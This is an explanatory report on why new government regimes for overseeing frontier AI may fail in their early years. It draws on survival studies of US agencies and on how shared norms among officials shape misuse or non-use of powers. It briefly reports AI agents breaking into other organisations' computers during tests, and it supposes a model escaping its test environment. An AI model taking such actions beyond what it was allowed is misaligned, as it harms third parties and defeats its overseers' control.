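# Design risks in the early years of new AI oversight regimes

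## What is an early-period risk in AI oversight?

Early-period risk is the part of an institution's chance of serious failure that comes from being new and falls as the institution gains experience. In AI, these institutions are oversight regimes, meaning the laws, bodies, officials and procedures through which a government supervises AI developers. They mainly cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Almost all of these regimes are young. The European Union has been able to fine the developers of such models only since August 2026. New York's penalties begin in January 2027, and Australia has announced a regulator but has not yet published a draft law for it.

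### What an oversight regime does

An oversight regime can collect information, test models, set duties, order changes and punish. Most regimes do only some of this.

The rest of oversight depends on information. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Officials can also request information. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the EU AI Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. How useful such requests are depends on the legal powers of the officials who make them. *Foundations for the future*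 (Stix, 2021), a study of how governments might build AI institutions, distinguishes investigators who must rely on public documents and goodwill from those with a legal right to internal records.

The US AI Safety Institute had no legal power to test models before release, so it tested them with the companies' agreement. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk about his ten months on its staff, Reich (2025) recalled that he and his colleagues took care to say that they did not certify models as safe. British ministers want more than voluntary access, and in October 2026 they tabled a clause that would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

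Duties bind developers whether or not an official is checking. California, New York and Illinois have built the duties they impose around transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks (a company's published account of how it finds and limits serious risks from its models) (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Illinois also requires annual independent audits from 2028 (Tam, *United States*).

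Orders and penalties are the strongest tools. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department directed the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The directive was based on the Export Administration Regulations, according to Dasgupta (2026), in *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive*. In Europe the Commission can restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

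Elsewhere the strong powers are still only planned. The US federal government has mostly preferred voluntary arrangements, and Tam notes that bipartisan bills for mandatory audits and shutdown mechanisms have not become law. On 4 October 2026, President Donald Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by his intelligence director, Jay Clayton (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It has 120 days to write a report, and its charter covers recommendations under existing authorities (Cybernews, *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*). Trump had not said what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. Australia's government announced its regulator on 10 November 2026. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*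 (2026) lists six proposed duties for companies, including independent evaluation of their models. The prime minister promised "significant penalties" (Mayger, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, 2026).

As of December 2026 the main bodies and laws were these:

| Body or law | Legal basis | Strongest power | Date the power began | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
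| AI Office, European Commission | EU AI Act | Restrict access to a model; fine up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million | 2 August 2026 | Stan |
| US Commerce Department | Export Administration Regulations | Bar foreign nationals from a named model | Older power; first known use on a frontier model 12 June 2026 | National Law Review |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Presidential announcement | Recommendations; no other power announced | Announced 4 October 2026 | Cybernews |
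| California | SB 53 | Require safety frameworks and incident reports | January 2026 | The Paypers |
| New York's DIGIT office | RAISE Act | Fine up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 | The Paypers |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Require independent audits | Law from 2027, audits from 2028 | Tam |
| United Kingdom | Clause proposed for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Inspect companies and test their platforms | Not in force | Smith |
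| Australia's planned regulator | No draft law yet | "Significant penalties" | No date | Piper Alderman |

The Commerce Department is an odd member of this list because it is an old body that used an old power in a new way. A body, a law or a single power can be new, and the case for an early-period risk differs depending on which one is.

### Three claims in one

The thesis that new AI oversight regimes are especially likely to go wrong contains three claims:

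1. A regime is more likely to fail in its first years than later.
2. Part of the cause is that its officials have few shared norms, the unwritten expectations about how they should and should not use their powers.
3. Part of the cause is latent design flaws, defects in a rule or procedure that stay hidden until someone uses it.

The claim about age concerns the hazard rate, which is the chance that something fails in a given period if it has not failed before. Counting failures is not enough to measure this rate, because the number of survivors also changes. Suppose that governments set up 100 agencies in the same year, and that 10 fail in the first year and 9 of the remaining 90 fail in the second. The hazard rate is 10% in both years, so the agencies became no safer with age. If instead 5 of the 90 fail in the second year and 3 of the remaining 85 in the third, the hazard rate falls from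 10% to about 5.6% and then 3.5%. Researchers on organisations use the term "liability of newness" for the hypothesis that this second pattern is the usual one and that youth itself is the reason.

An agency's age alone cannot confirm the claim that missing norms cause early failures. A test could compare two agencies founded in the same year, one that recruits a team that has worked together for a decade at an established regulator and one that recruits strangers. If the claim is right, the agency of strangers should do worse. If both do equally badly, the cause is something else about being new, such as having few political allies.

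If latent design flaws are the cause, failures should cluster around first use, when officials first apply a legal power or procedure to a real case. An agency's age would then matter only because first uses tend to come early. A twenty-year-old agency using its emergency powers for the first time would be as exposed to such flaws as an agency that opened last month.

The EU's AI Act may already contain such a flaw, because it largely exempts research and testing that take place before a model goes on the market. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists doubt the Act covers such incidents, while a Commission official holds that it can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the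 EU market. Lawyers were still contesting the point in October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The exemption may be a flaw or what legislators intended, but it became a practical problem only once officials had an actual case to consider.

Some of the three claims can be true while others are false. Missing norms and hidden flaws might both do damage in the early years while the overall hazard rate stays flat, because other dangers, such as industry influence, grow as a regulator ages. The hazard rate might also fall for reasons unrelated to norms or drafting.

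### What counts as failure

An oversight body can fail in four ways. The simplest is abolition, when a government closes the body or lets it lapse. Several governments have tried appointing commissioners for future generations, officials who represent future people in policy-making, and Stix reports that most of these efforts soon failed.

Another early-period risk is misuse of a power. A clear case would be an official demanding a company's confidential safety records to punish it for criticising the government. The opposite risk is that a regulator fails to use a power when the situation calls for it. For example, it might learn that a model has broken out of its test environment and have the authority to suspend it, but do nothing because nobody is sure who should sign the order. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reflects a similar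 worry. Its signatories want the Commission to be ready to go beyond information requests to evaluations, market removal and fines. They also want it to build the capacity to check developers' claims, since the most demanding obligations rest on the developers' own declarations.

The last form is slowness. An agency has failed if it takes nine months to reach a sound judgement on a model that the developer replaces after four.

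Abolition is the easiest of these risks to count because it has a date, but it is a poor proxy for the others. A regulator that never does anything controversial may survive for decades, and a government may close a body because its work is finished. If researchers find that young agencies close more often, they can therefore infer little about whether young agencies abuse their powers more often, and they need separate evidence for that. Misuse and non-use are also hard to reduce together, since a rule that makes one rarer tends to make the other more common. For example, if three officials must approve every order, the regulator will issue fewer bad orders but also fewer necessary ones.

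### Three things that look like early-period risk

A simple formula helps to keep early-period risk apart from its neighbours. Let $h(t)$ be the chance that a regime of age $t$ fails in the coming year. Then

$$h(t) = c + e(t)$$

where $c$ stands for all the causes that experience does not cure and $e(t)$ for the part that shrinks with experience. Only $e(t)$ is early-period risk. If a regime has an 8% chance of failure in its first year and a 3% chance once it has settled, its early-period risk in that first year is 5 percentage points. (The figures are invented. No estimate for AI oversight appears to exist.)

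Bad design that never improves belongs in $c$, because it can leave a regime just as dangerous in its twentieth year as in its first. A latent flaw counts towards early-period risk only if someone repairs it after it shows. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), a paper on AI governance and complex systems, argues that "persistence in ineffective rules is not stability; it is fragility", and so advises regulators to build organisations that reward revision.

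Some of the difficulty of overseeing AI comes from the task itself, and even an agency with long experience in another field would face it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that human oversight is meaningful only where reviewers have visibility, expertise, authority and the practical capacity to act, and that autonomous systems undermine the visibility. The danger is formal compliance without real control. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists similar problems for any AI governance body, public or private: the technology changes quickly and is hard to define, some of the technical questions have no good answers yet, and experts are hard to hire.

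A new oversight body may also lack secure funding. Congress never authorised or funded the US AI Safety Institute, and Reich says it ran on "basically couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget. The staff was very small, and Reich was on loan from Stanford University at no cost to the government. Established agencies have funding problems too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* cites the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, which faced a possible budget cut in 2025 despite bipartisan support for its work.

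These causes overlap. New bodies often have few resources because they have not yet secured a place in the budget, so a fair test has to compare young and old bodies with similar resources. This comparison is worth making because the causes need different remedies. For example, more funding will not produce shared norms by itself, and a badly drafted statute will not improve with time. With AI, $c$ may also change. If models become harder to supervise each year, a regime could be learning quickly and still look no safer than when it began.

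### Who makes the argument

A direct statement of the whole thesis by a writer on AI governance is hard to find, but parts of it appear in the literature.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an influential proposal for licensing and safety standards, probably comes closest to describing an early-period risk. It warns that premature government action could harden into rules that no longer fit, and that regulators without enough expertise may fall under the influence of the companies they supervise and do less to enforce the rules. But an old agency can also lack expertise, and the paper does not claim that the danger falls as an agency ages.

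Others stress how long early choices last. Stix argues that new institutions are hard to change once they exist, so founding decisions constrain or speed up whatever governments try later. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, reach a similar view from the history of the internet, where early technical decisions persisted after their risks were clear. These arguments differ from the early-period thesis, though they are easily confused with it, and in one respect they count against it. If founding mistakes lock in, they can cause harm at any point in the regime's life and experience does not reduce that harm, which corresponds to a large $c$ in the formula.

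Reich goes furthest on norms, calling AI an immature discipline whose professional norms are far less developed than those of medical research or law. He thinks legislation that ignores experts' norms and standards is inert or unenforceable. He is referring to AI researchers, though. It is plausible that his point also applies to the officials who supervise them, but he does not make that inference.

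Some scholars want an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. The literature review *International AI Institutions* reports Roberts's objection that AI governance is institutionally too immature for one, since almost two decades of international scientific assessments came before the climate panel. This comes close to saying that a formal body needs an existing practice to build on. However, the objection concerns a scientific panel, which has no power to misuse.

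*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that governments can put regulatory capacity to bad ends, and that abuses of rights could spread if officials gain close control over how people use AI. A new regulator with eleven staff cannot monitor much. If misuse depends on capacity, it could become more likely as a regime matures, even as the regulator becomes less likely to be abolished or to act slowly.

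None of these works gives failure rates by age for any kind of oversight body, so evidence on this has to come from public organisations outside AI.

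## Do new public bodies fail more often in their first years?

Much of the research on this question uses records of US federal agencies. Young agencies close more often than old ones, but the risk of closure seems to peak several years after an agency opens. It is unclear whether agencies become safer as they age or whether the weak ones close early and leave the strong ones behind.

### Newness and adolescence

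The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe proposed the liability of newness in a 1965 book chapter. He gave four reasons why young organisations should fail more often than old ones:

1. Their members have to learn new roles, and nobody who held the job before can teach them.
2. Someone has to invent those roles and work out how they fit together, which takes time and causes conflict.
3. Many members are strangers who do not yet know whom they can trust.
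4. The organisation has no stable ties with the people it serves.

*Liability of Newness* quotes him as saying that the problem applied "especially" to new types of organisation. An AI regulator is closer to being a new type than a new food inspectorate is, because the food inspectorate can copy job descriptions and manuals from inspectorates elsewhere.

Later researchers found that some organisations are fairly safe at first and become more likely to fail after a few months or years, a pattern they called the "liability of adolescence". Ruef (2002), in *Unpacking the Liability of Aging*, describes the usual explanation, that a new organisation can live on its starting money and its supporters' goodwill even if it performs badly. Once these run out, the risk of failure rises until the organisation finds new support. He suggests that the risk also rises because new firms put off some risky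 steps, such as hiring staff or delivering a first product, and each step can expose a weakness when they take it. If regulators do the same, their risk of failure would rise around their first investigation or fine.

Under both hypotheses, risk falls in the long run, so only data from the first years can distinguish them. The hazard rate is highest on the opening day if Stinchcombe is right, but rises to a peak before falling if the adolescence hypothesis is right.

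### How long US agencies last

Political scientists long expected government agencies to follow Stinchcombe's pattern. Anthony Downs wrote in 1967 that "the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die", because agencies build alliances with the groups they serve. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) tested his claim on US agencies created between 1946 and 1997.

They began with a mathematical model of a politician who has created an agency and does not know whether it will do its job. News about the agency is rare and usually bad, such as a scandal or an accident. Closing it is costly and practically irreversible, so the politician waits for more evidence. The model therefore predicts few closures at first, then a rise as politicians learn which agencies are failing, and later a decline. The records fitted this prediction: over an agency's first 50 years,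 the risk of closure was highest at five years.

Closure was common in this period. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that 62% of the agencies created since 1946 had gone by 1997. (The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, a summary of his article, puts it at 251 of 426, or 59%.)

In *Does organizational adaptation really matter*, Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016) studied 142 independent agencies, which stand outside the cabinet departments, over the years 1933 to 2011. By the end of 2011, 74 of them had ended, 41 within 12 years of their creation. That count alone does not show that an agency's risk of ending in a given year falls as it ages.

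Van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining the survival of public organizations*, estimated the rate itself for the same 142 agencies. They divided agency lives into four age bands and let each band have its own risk, so they did not have to assume that the curve had any particular shape. Their basic model allowed for differences in budget, legal basis and a few other features. A fuller model also allowed for changes in an agency's mission and for the number of agencies that existed at the time. Their coefficients convert into the following ratios, with agencies under three years old set at 1:

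| Age of agency | Relative risk of closure, basic model | Relative risk of closure, fuller model |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 years | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 to 9 years | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 9 to 18 years | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Over 18 years | 0.8 | 1.7 |

In both models, danger peaks when an agency is between three and nine years old, which agrees with Carpenter and Lewis. The models differ on whether the newest agencies are safer than the oldest, and the margins of error are too wide to settle it. An agency in its first three years was in about as much danger as one in its second decade. The researchers chose the age bands that fitted their data best, which may make the peak look sharper than it is.

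The timing of the peak may have more to do with elections than with experience. Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues found that agencies were much less likely to be closed while the president who had created them was in office. The risk rose under a successor, even one from the same party, and was greatest when many agencies were competing for money. They suggest that a young agency loses its protector before it has built a reputation or a network of its own, although they call this speculative. Lewis also names political turnover as a main cause of closure, but he emphasizes opponents of an agency coming to power.

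Another study from the Leiden group, Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen's *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (2010), followed the 63 federal bodies created in Franklin Roosevelt's first term, from 1933 to 1936, which all started in similar conditions. Of these, 19 lasted five years or less and 54% lasted no more than 12 years. Sixteen still existed in 2007. Few closed in middle age. A Democratic president and Congress closed 83% of the bodies that ended, so political opponents were not the main cause. Some bodies had finished their work. The eight set up to relieve poverty and unemployment lost their purpose when the emergency passed, and they lasted eight years on average, compared with 31 for the rest.

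### Does the initial design matter?

In some of these studies, an agency's starting conditions predict its survival better than its age does. Boin and colleagues found that the independent agencies in the bottom quarter by budget had 3.3 times the others' risk of closure. A built-in expiry date multiplied the risk by 2.8. The researchers also ranked agencies by legal basis on a four-step scale, from those created by an act of Congress down to those created by a departmental or military order, and each step down multiplied the risk by about 1.6.

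Among the New Deal bodies, Boin and colleagues found no clear effect of expiry dates or legal basis, and the effects of some design choices changed over time. Bodies run by a board were more likely to close in their early years than bodies run by a single administrator, but less likely to after about six and a half years. Bodies outside the existing bureaucracy followed the same pattern, with the change at about five and a half years. The exact ages are not very reliable, because the sample has only 63 bodies, all from one unusual period. Still, the reversal is a reason not to judge a regulator's design by its first few years.

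The study of independent agencies tracked changes in official mission statements to test whether agencies that adapt live longer, as one might expect if agencies became safer by learning. Agencies that changed their mission a year before Congress changed the law that governed them had about seven times the usual risk of closure, while those that changed it two years after the law had about an eighth of the usual risk.

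An agency that senses trouble may rewrite its mission to save itself, so this finding doesn't prove that initiative leads to abolition. The researchers also admit that a mission statement may not show what an agency really does, and that they may have missed many small improvements. For example, a regulator could spend ten years learning to write better orders without changing its mission statement. The finding does weaken the idea that experience reliably protects an agency from abolition.

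### A comparison with new firms

New businesses show a pattern closer to the one Stinchcombe described. In *“The liability of newness” revisited*, Yang and Aldrich (2017) followed 1,030 American start-ups from their founders' first steps, using annual interviews from 2005 to 2011. About half ended in that time. The monthly failure rate fell from 3.1% at the beginning to 1.5% by the fortieth month, with no early period of low failure.

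Yang and Aldrich think that earlier researchers underestimated the initial risk of failure because they took their samples from official registers, which omit businesses that collapse before their owners register them. For comparison, they cite a study of firms registered in Munich in which the monthly failure rate peaked at only 1.8%.

The same bias may affect the research on agencies. Boin and his co-authors identified agencies from the US Government Manual, an official directory first published in 1935. A New Deal body that opened in 1933 and closed in 1934 would be missing from their list. If there were many such bodies, the true risk in the first years was higher than estimated, and part of the later peak results from gaps in the records.

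However, firms are a weak guide to agencies. Most firms close because they run out of money or their owners give up, while agencies close when politicians decide to close them. Agencies also start with a mandate and usually a budget, and they do not have to find customers. The causes of failure may also differ. More than half of the start-ups in Yang and Aldrich's sample had a single owner, so distrust among strangers can hardly explain most of their failures.

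Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues reply that agencies also compete, for public money and political support. In their records, the risk of closure rose with the number of agencies once there were more than 66. This is a good reason to think that similar forces act on both kinds of organisation, but it does not make a monthly failure rate for start-ups a sensible estimate for a government regulator.

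### How a falling hazard rate can mislead

A group's hazard rate can fall even if none of its members becomes safer. Suppose governments create 100 bodies. Half are fragile and have a 20% chance of abolition every year, perhaps because they have no statute and little support in parliament. The other half are robust and have a 2% chance. These chances stay the same as the bodies age.

In the first year, governments abolish 10 of the fragile bodies and one of the robust ones. That is 11 out of 100, a hazard rate of 11%. The second year starts with 40 fragile bodies and 49 robust ones. The fragile share has shrunk, so the hazard rate for the whole group is lower. In general, the rate in year $t$ is

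$$h(t) = \frac{0.20 \times 50 \times 0.8^{t-1} + 0.02 \times 50 \times 0.98^{t-1}}{50 \times 0.8^{t-1} + 50 \times 0.98^{t-1}}$$

The top line is the number of bodies that governments can be expected to abolish that year, and the bottom line is the number that still exist when the year begins. Some values, with the bodies rounded to whole numbers, are:

| Year | Fragile bodies at start | Robust bodies at start | Hazard rate for the group |
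|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 11.0% |
| 2 | 40 | 49 | 10.1% |
| 5 | 20 | 46 | 7.5% |
| 10 | 7 | 42 | 4.5% |

The risk in the last column falls by more than half over ten years because the fragile bodies drop out, not because any individual body becomes safer. In the formula $h(t) = c + e(t)$, every body in this example has an $e(t)$ of zero, so none has any early-period risk. The bodies differ only in $c$.

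If age itself lowers the risk of failure, a government that has just set up a regulator has reason to protect it through a difficult first few years. If the failure rate falls with age only because fragile bodies fail first, waiting does nothing for a fragile regulator, and the government would have to fix whatever makes it fragile.

Ruef argues that many apparent effects of age may arise from differences of this kind, and he expects those effects to shrink or even disappear once researchers account for the differences. He collected data on 766 firms founded between 1945 and 1999 to measure what other researchers had left out, such as the resources founders could supply and the steps they took to build the organisation. The studies of agencies account for budget, legal basis and expiry dates. But Boin and his co-authors say they did not measure political support directly, and support is probably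 one of the main differences between a fragile agency and a robust one.

Selection cannot explain the higher risk between three and nine years, though. If each body's risk is constant, the hazard rate for a mix of fragile and robust bodies falls from the start or stays flat, but never rises. The rise must therefore have some other cause, such as the departure of a founding president or gaps in the early records. Selection could still account for much of the decline after the ninth year, which is the part that looks most like the benefit of experience.

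### Why abolition is a poor measure of malfunction

The closure rate, even if estimated exactly, is a poor measure of how well agencies work. The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation, one of the 63 New Deal bodies, opened in 1934, and the government abolished it in 1989 after the savings and loan crisis. It would have counted as a survivor for 55 years, including the years when the crisis was developing.

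Good agencies can close for reasons that have little to do with their work. In 1995, a new Republican majority in the US Congress eliminated the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on the effects of new technology. The official reason was to save money, but Carpenter and Lewis note that many Republicans also resented the office's expansion into subjects such as health care. A researcher who counted this closure as a failure of the office would be mistaking a political change for poor performance.

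Public finances also distort the count. Closing an agency costs money at first, because the government must compensate staff and often pay another body to take over the work. Carpenter and Lewis found that closures were less likely when the federal deficit was high. A bad agency may therefore survive because the government cannot afford to close it.

Researchers also don't agree on what counts as closure. The Leiden group includes mergers and splits, and eight of the 74 endings among the independent agencies were mergers, replacements or similar changes. Lewis used a broader definition, under which a body could count as new if it changed its name and functions. For example, when the National Archives became the National Archives and Records Service in 1949, it kept its building, staff and head, so the Leiden group treated it as the same organisation. Under Lewis's definition, it would have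 counted as one body closing and another opening. His 62% and the Leiden group's 52% are therefore not directly comparable.

A policy can also outlive the agency that ran it, a distinction Greasley and Hanretty (2016) draw in their work on agencies in parliamentary systems. When Republicans wanted to abolish the US Department of Energy in 1996, Hazel O'Leary, then energy secretary, told Congress that most of the department's programmes would continue anyway because the law required them.

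The most important problem for the early-period thesis is the delay between an agency going wrong and closing. If politicians wait for several pieces of bad news before they act, an agency that closes in its fifth year may have gone wrong in its second. The low closure rate in the first three years is therefore equally compatible with many early mistakes and very few, so survival records cannot show how common early mistakes are.

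### What this means for AI bodies

The clearest lesson for AI is that a US body with a small budget and no statute is likely to be most at risk when the president who created it leaves office. Donald Trump's Super Intelligence Force has at least one of these weaknesses, since it is based on a presidential announcement rather than a statute. But it is a temporary task force, so its closure would not necessarily be a failure.

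Other AI bodies resemble the agencies in these studies much less. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, and the Leiden group's study of independent agencies excluded offices inside larger organisations because such offices close more easily. Australia's regulator will work under a parliamentary government. Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in other countries, and they cite researchers who studied Irish state agencies and dispute the link between a weak legal basis and early closure. The US Commerce Department is not a new body, so its age gives no indication of the risk.

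AI oversight bodies will not produce useful survival statistics for a long time. If eight bodies each had a hypothetical 5% yearly risk of abolition, about one would close every two and a half years. That is too few cases to detect a peak at year five, let alone to separate the effects of experience and selection. A better test would be to record the same regulators' mistakes each year, such as orders that courts overturn and serious incident reports that officials fail to act on.

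## What goes wrong when officials share few norms?

No law can cover every decision an official has to make. In an established agency, colleagues' expectations settle much of what the law leaves open. A new agency has few such expectations, so an official may misuse a power without knowing that the use is unusual, and colleagues may not object to deliberate misuse. The main counter-argument is that regulators do their best work when they are young, and that the norms they develop later often favour the industry they supervise.

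### How unwritten rules fill gaps in the law

*State Agency Discretion and Entrepreneurship in Regulated Markets* (Grandy and Hiatt, 2020) defines discretion as the flexibility the law gives regulators to interpret and carry out elected officials' policies. It cites a comparison of how two US states ran Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, in the 1990s. Alaska's legislature wrote a brief explanation of enrolment and let the agency decide whom to enrol, while Florida's defined who qualified and wrote detailed rules for exemptions. Legislators often leave gaps because agency staff know more about the subject and because detailed drafting takes time, and both reasons apply strongly to AI.

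When officials share few norms, they can fall back on personal opinion. Grandy and Hiatt cite another study, of California's school districts, in which officials with more discretion let their own views on fairness shape how they carried out policy.

Custom can fill gaps in the law. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule discusses an example in *Conventions of Agency Independence* (2013). The 1934 law that created the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator, does not expressly protect its members from dismissal by the president, but for decades presidents and judges behaved as if it did.

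Officials learn an agency's customs from its files, its training and their colleagues. Suppose an official at a forty-year-old regulator wants to see a company's internal emails. Her files show how her predecessors handled thirty similar requests, her training covered the usual limits, and the lawyer who checks her draft will ask why she wants emails when her colleagues normally ask for test results. None of these limits is in the statute. At a regulator in its third month, the files are empty, nobody has written the training course, and the lawyer started last week. An official's request there will probably become the model for the next one, even if she asks for too much.

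The US AI Safety Institute made a decision of this kind in 2024, when it helped to launch an international network of similar institutes. No statute or precedent settled who could join. Reich describes two defensible principles. A network based on democracy and human rights would exclude China, while one based on open science would admit any willing government. A third option was to stay vague and put off the decision. The network began with ten government members, not including China.

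### People with different habits

A new agency also hires people who learned their habits elsewhere. In June 2025, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits. The think tank IFP lists borrowing staff from other institutions and agencies as one way to fill short-term gaps at CAISI.

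If a test shows that a model can help someone make a dangerous virus, a former university researcher may want to publish the result, a former company engineer may want to tell only the developer, and a former intelligence officer may want to classify it. Each would be acting properly by the standards of their last job.

Reich recalls a small clash of this sort at a staff retreat in summer 2024, when the institute had 20 to 25 people. A colleague thanked everyone for giving up better-paid work in industry. Reich objected that working for a democratic government on the most consequential technology of the century was plainly better than a job at a start-up. The disagreement was harmless, but it suggests that the staff did not yet share one view of their jobs.

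A norm also needs people who will notice and punish a breach. Reich gives an example from biology, where leading scientists called for a voluntary ban on using CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, on human embryos. A Chinese researcher used it anyway, and conference organisers and journal editors shut him out. Reich said in 2025 that he was still waiting to hear of an AI developer whose career had suffered for breaking a norm without breaking the law. When Dean Ball left his post as a White House AI adviser that August, he wrote that there were still "norms to be established", according to FedScoop's *Lynne Parker exits White House following publication of AI plan*. An AI agency that recruits from this field therefore cannot expect its staff to bring settled norms.

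Outsiders also have trouble recognising a breach. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department removed details of CAISI's testing agreements with three companies from its website in May 2026, without explanation, and that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June. In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained to the department that some results on Chinese models no longer appeared. Yet NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so at least one assessment came out after mid-June. If a national statistics office skipped its monthly unemployment figures, journalists would notice the same day. CAISI has no comparable record of regular publication, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the missing reports reflect political interference, a security precaution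 or a change of plan.

### Three signatures

Shared norms matter most when someone gives an improper order. Suppose that a minister wants a company's confidential safety records in order to punish it for criticising the government, and that three officials must sign the demand. If each official objects with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one objects is

$$1-(1-p)^3$$

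If the three officials don't agree on what the power is for, each one's chance of objecting, $p$, might be 0.2, and at least one of them objects 49% of the time. If all three have learned that the power is only for safety investigations, $p$ might be 0.8, and the chance that at least one objects rises to 99%.

Officials can also object to proper orders. Without shared norms, they may object almost at random, so each might have a 20% chance of objecting to any order, proper or improper. If one objection is enough to stop an order, the three officials would block 49% of both kinds, which makes the rule useless as a filter. If shared norms cut the chance of a mistaken objection to 5%, the officials would block 99% of improper orders but only 14% of proper ones. Better norms can therefore reduce both misuse and non-use, whereas requiring more signatures reduces misuse but increases non-use.

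These figures assume that the officials decide independently, but often they don't. They may have come from the same company, university or political campaign. In the extreme case, they always reach the same view, so three signatures protect no better than one, and the chance of an objection falls from 99% to 80%.

Fear of a superior does more damage. Suppose the three officials depend on the same director for promotion, and each one's chance of objecting drops to 10% when the director wants the order. The chance that at least one of them objects is then only 27%.

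| Situation | Chance that one official objects to an improper order | Chance that at least one of three objects |
|---|---|---|
| Weak norms, independent officials | 20% | 49% |
| Strong norms, independent officials | 80% | 99% |
| Strong norms, officials who always agree | 80% | 80% |
| Strong norms, but the director wants the order | 10% | 27% |

An auditor who looked only at average behaviour could miss this problem. If the director backs half of the improper orders, each official objects to 45% of them on average. Three officials who objected independently at that rate would catch 83% of improper orders, but these three catch only 63%.

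Recruiting US AI policy staff from a common source has already drawn criticism. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that a senior adviser and the staff he hired all had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and that some people regard this as a conflict of interest. The allegation concerns White House staff, not the AI Safety Institute, and shared ties do not prove that people think alike.

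Recruiting from many places makes officials' errors more independent, but a mixed team probably needs longer to develop common norms. Staff on loan may have one advantage in such a team, because a professor who will return to her university next year has less to fear from the director. The same is true of a signatory from outside the executive, such as a judge.

### Do early norms last?

A lack of shared norms may cause lasting problems, because bad early habits seem hard for officials to replace. New staff copy existing staff, and companies plan around how an agency handled its first cases. Stinchcombe's 1965 chapter, which introduced the liability of newness, also introduced the idea that organisations keep features from the period in which they were founded.

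Bommasani and colleagues call this kind of persistence path dependence, and their main example is the internet. Its designers wrote the first protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the connected machines. It spread out of his control and infected 5–10% of them within a day. Even so, security gaps persisted as the network grew and became commercial.

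The case has some bearing on norms because the protocols relied on trust among insiders, which gave little protection once strangers joined. But office habits are much easier to change than technical standards, since a new director can change how an agency issues orders within a week, while engineers who replace a protocol must update machines all over the world.

Research on public agencies does not settle the question. Boin and colleagues call the claim that an agency's early years shape its later development "often heard yet rarely investigated". Their study of New Deal agencies recorded formal features from the first two years, such as boards and expiry dates, but not how officials behaved.

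Staff turnover also limits how long a norm can last. If 20% of the founding staff leave each year, only about a third remain after five years, so the norm survives only if they teach it to their successors. Old organisations can lose norms this way too. An article in Lawfare criticised the loss in 2025 of officials experienced in interpreting the CHIPS Act, the US law that subsidises semiconductor production. An agency's age is therefore only a rough guide to how well its staff know past practice.

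### The case for young regulators

The political scientist Marver Bernstein took a much kinder view of young regulators in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). He divided a regulator's life into gestation, youth, maturity and old age. Public anger about an industry leads politicians to create the regulator, which starts with a crusading spirit. Then the public loses interest and the politicians move on, but the companies remain in daily contact with the staff. Officials come to value precedent, stability and good relations. In old age, the regulator mainly protects the industry, which later writers call capture.

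If Bernstein was right, the norms that narrow discretion in an old agency may be part of the problem. Suppose everyone at a regulator knows not to fine a large developer before giving its chief executive a chance to get the matter dropped. This norm is clear and widely shared, but bad. In the example of the three signatures, officials with such a norm would object to a justified fine and sign an unjustified waiver. The 99% figure is good news only if the officials share the right idea of what is improper.

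There is also some evidence that discretion can protect a regulator from industry. Grandy and Hiatt studied approvals of US hydroelectric plants from 1978 to 2014 and found that new companies did better relative to established ones where state agencies had more discretion. They argue that established companies get their way through elected officials, and that agency officials with more discretion can resist this pressure and follow a professional commitment to public service. One regulator they interviewed recalled a legislature passing a bill to exempt a single project from the rules.

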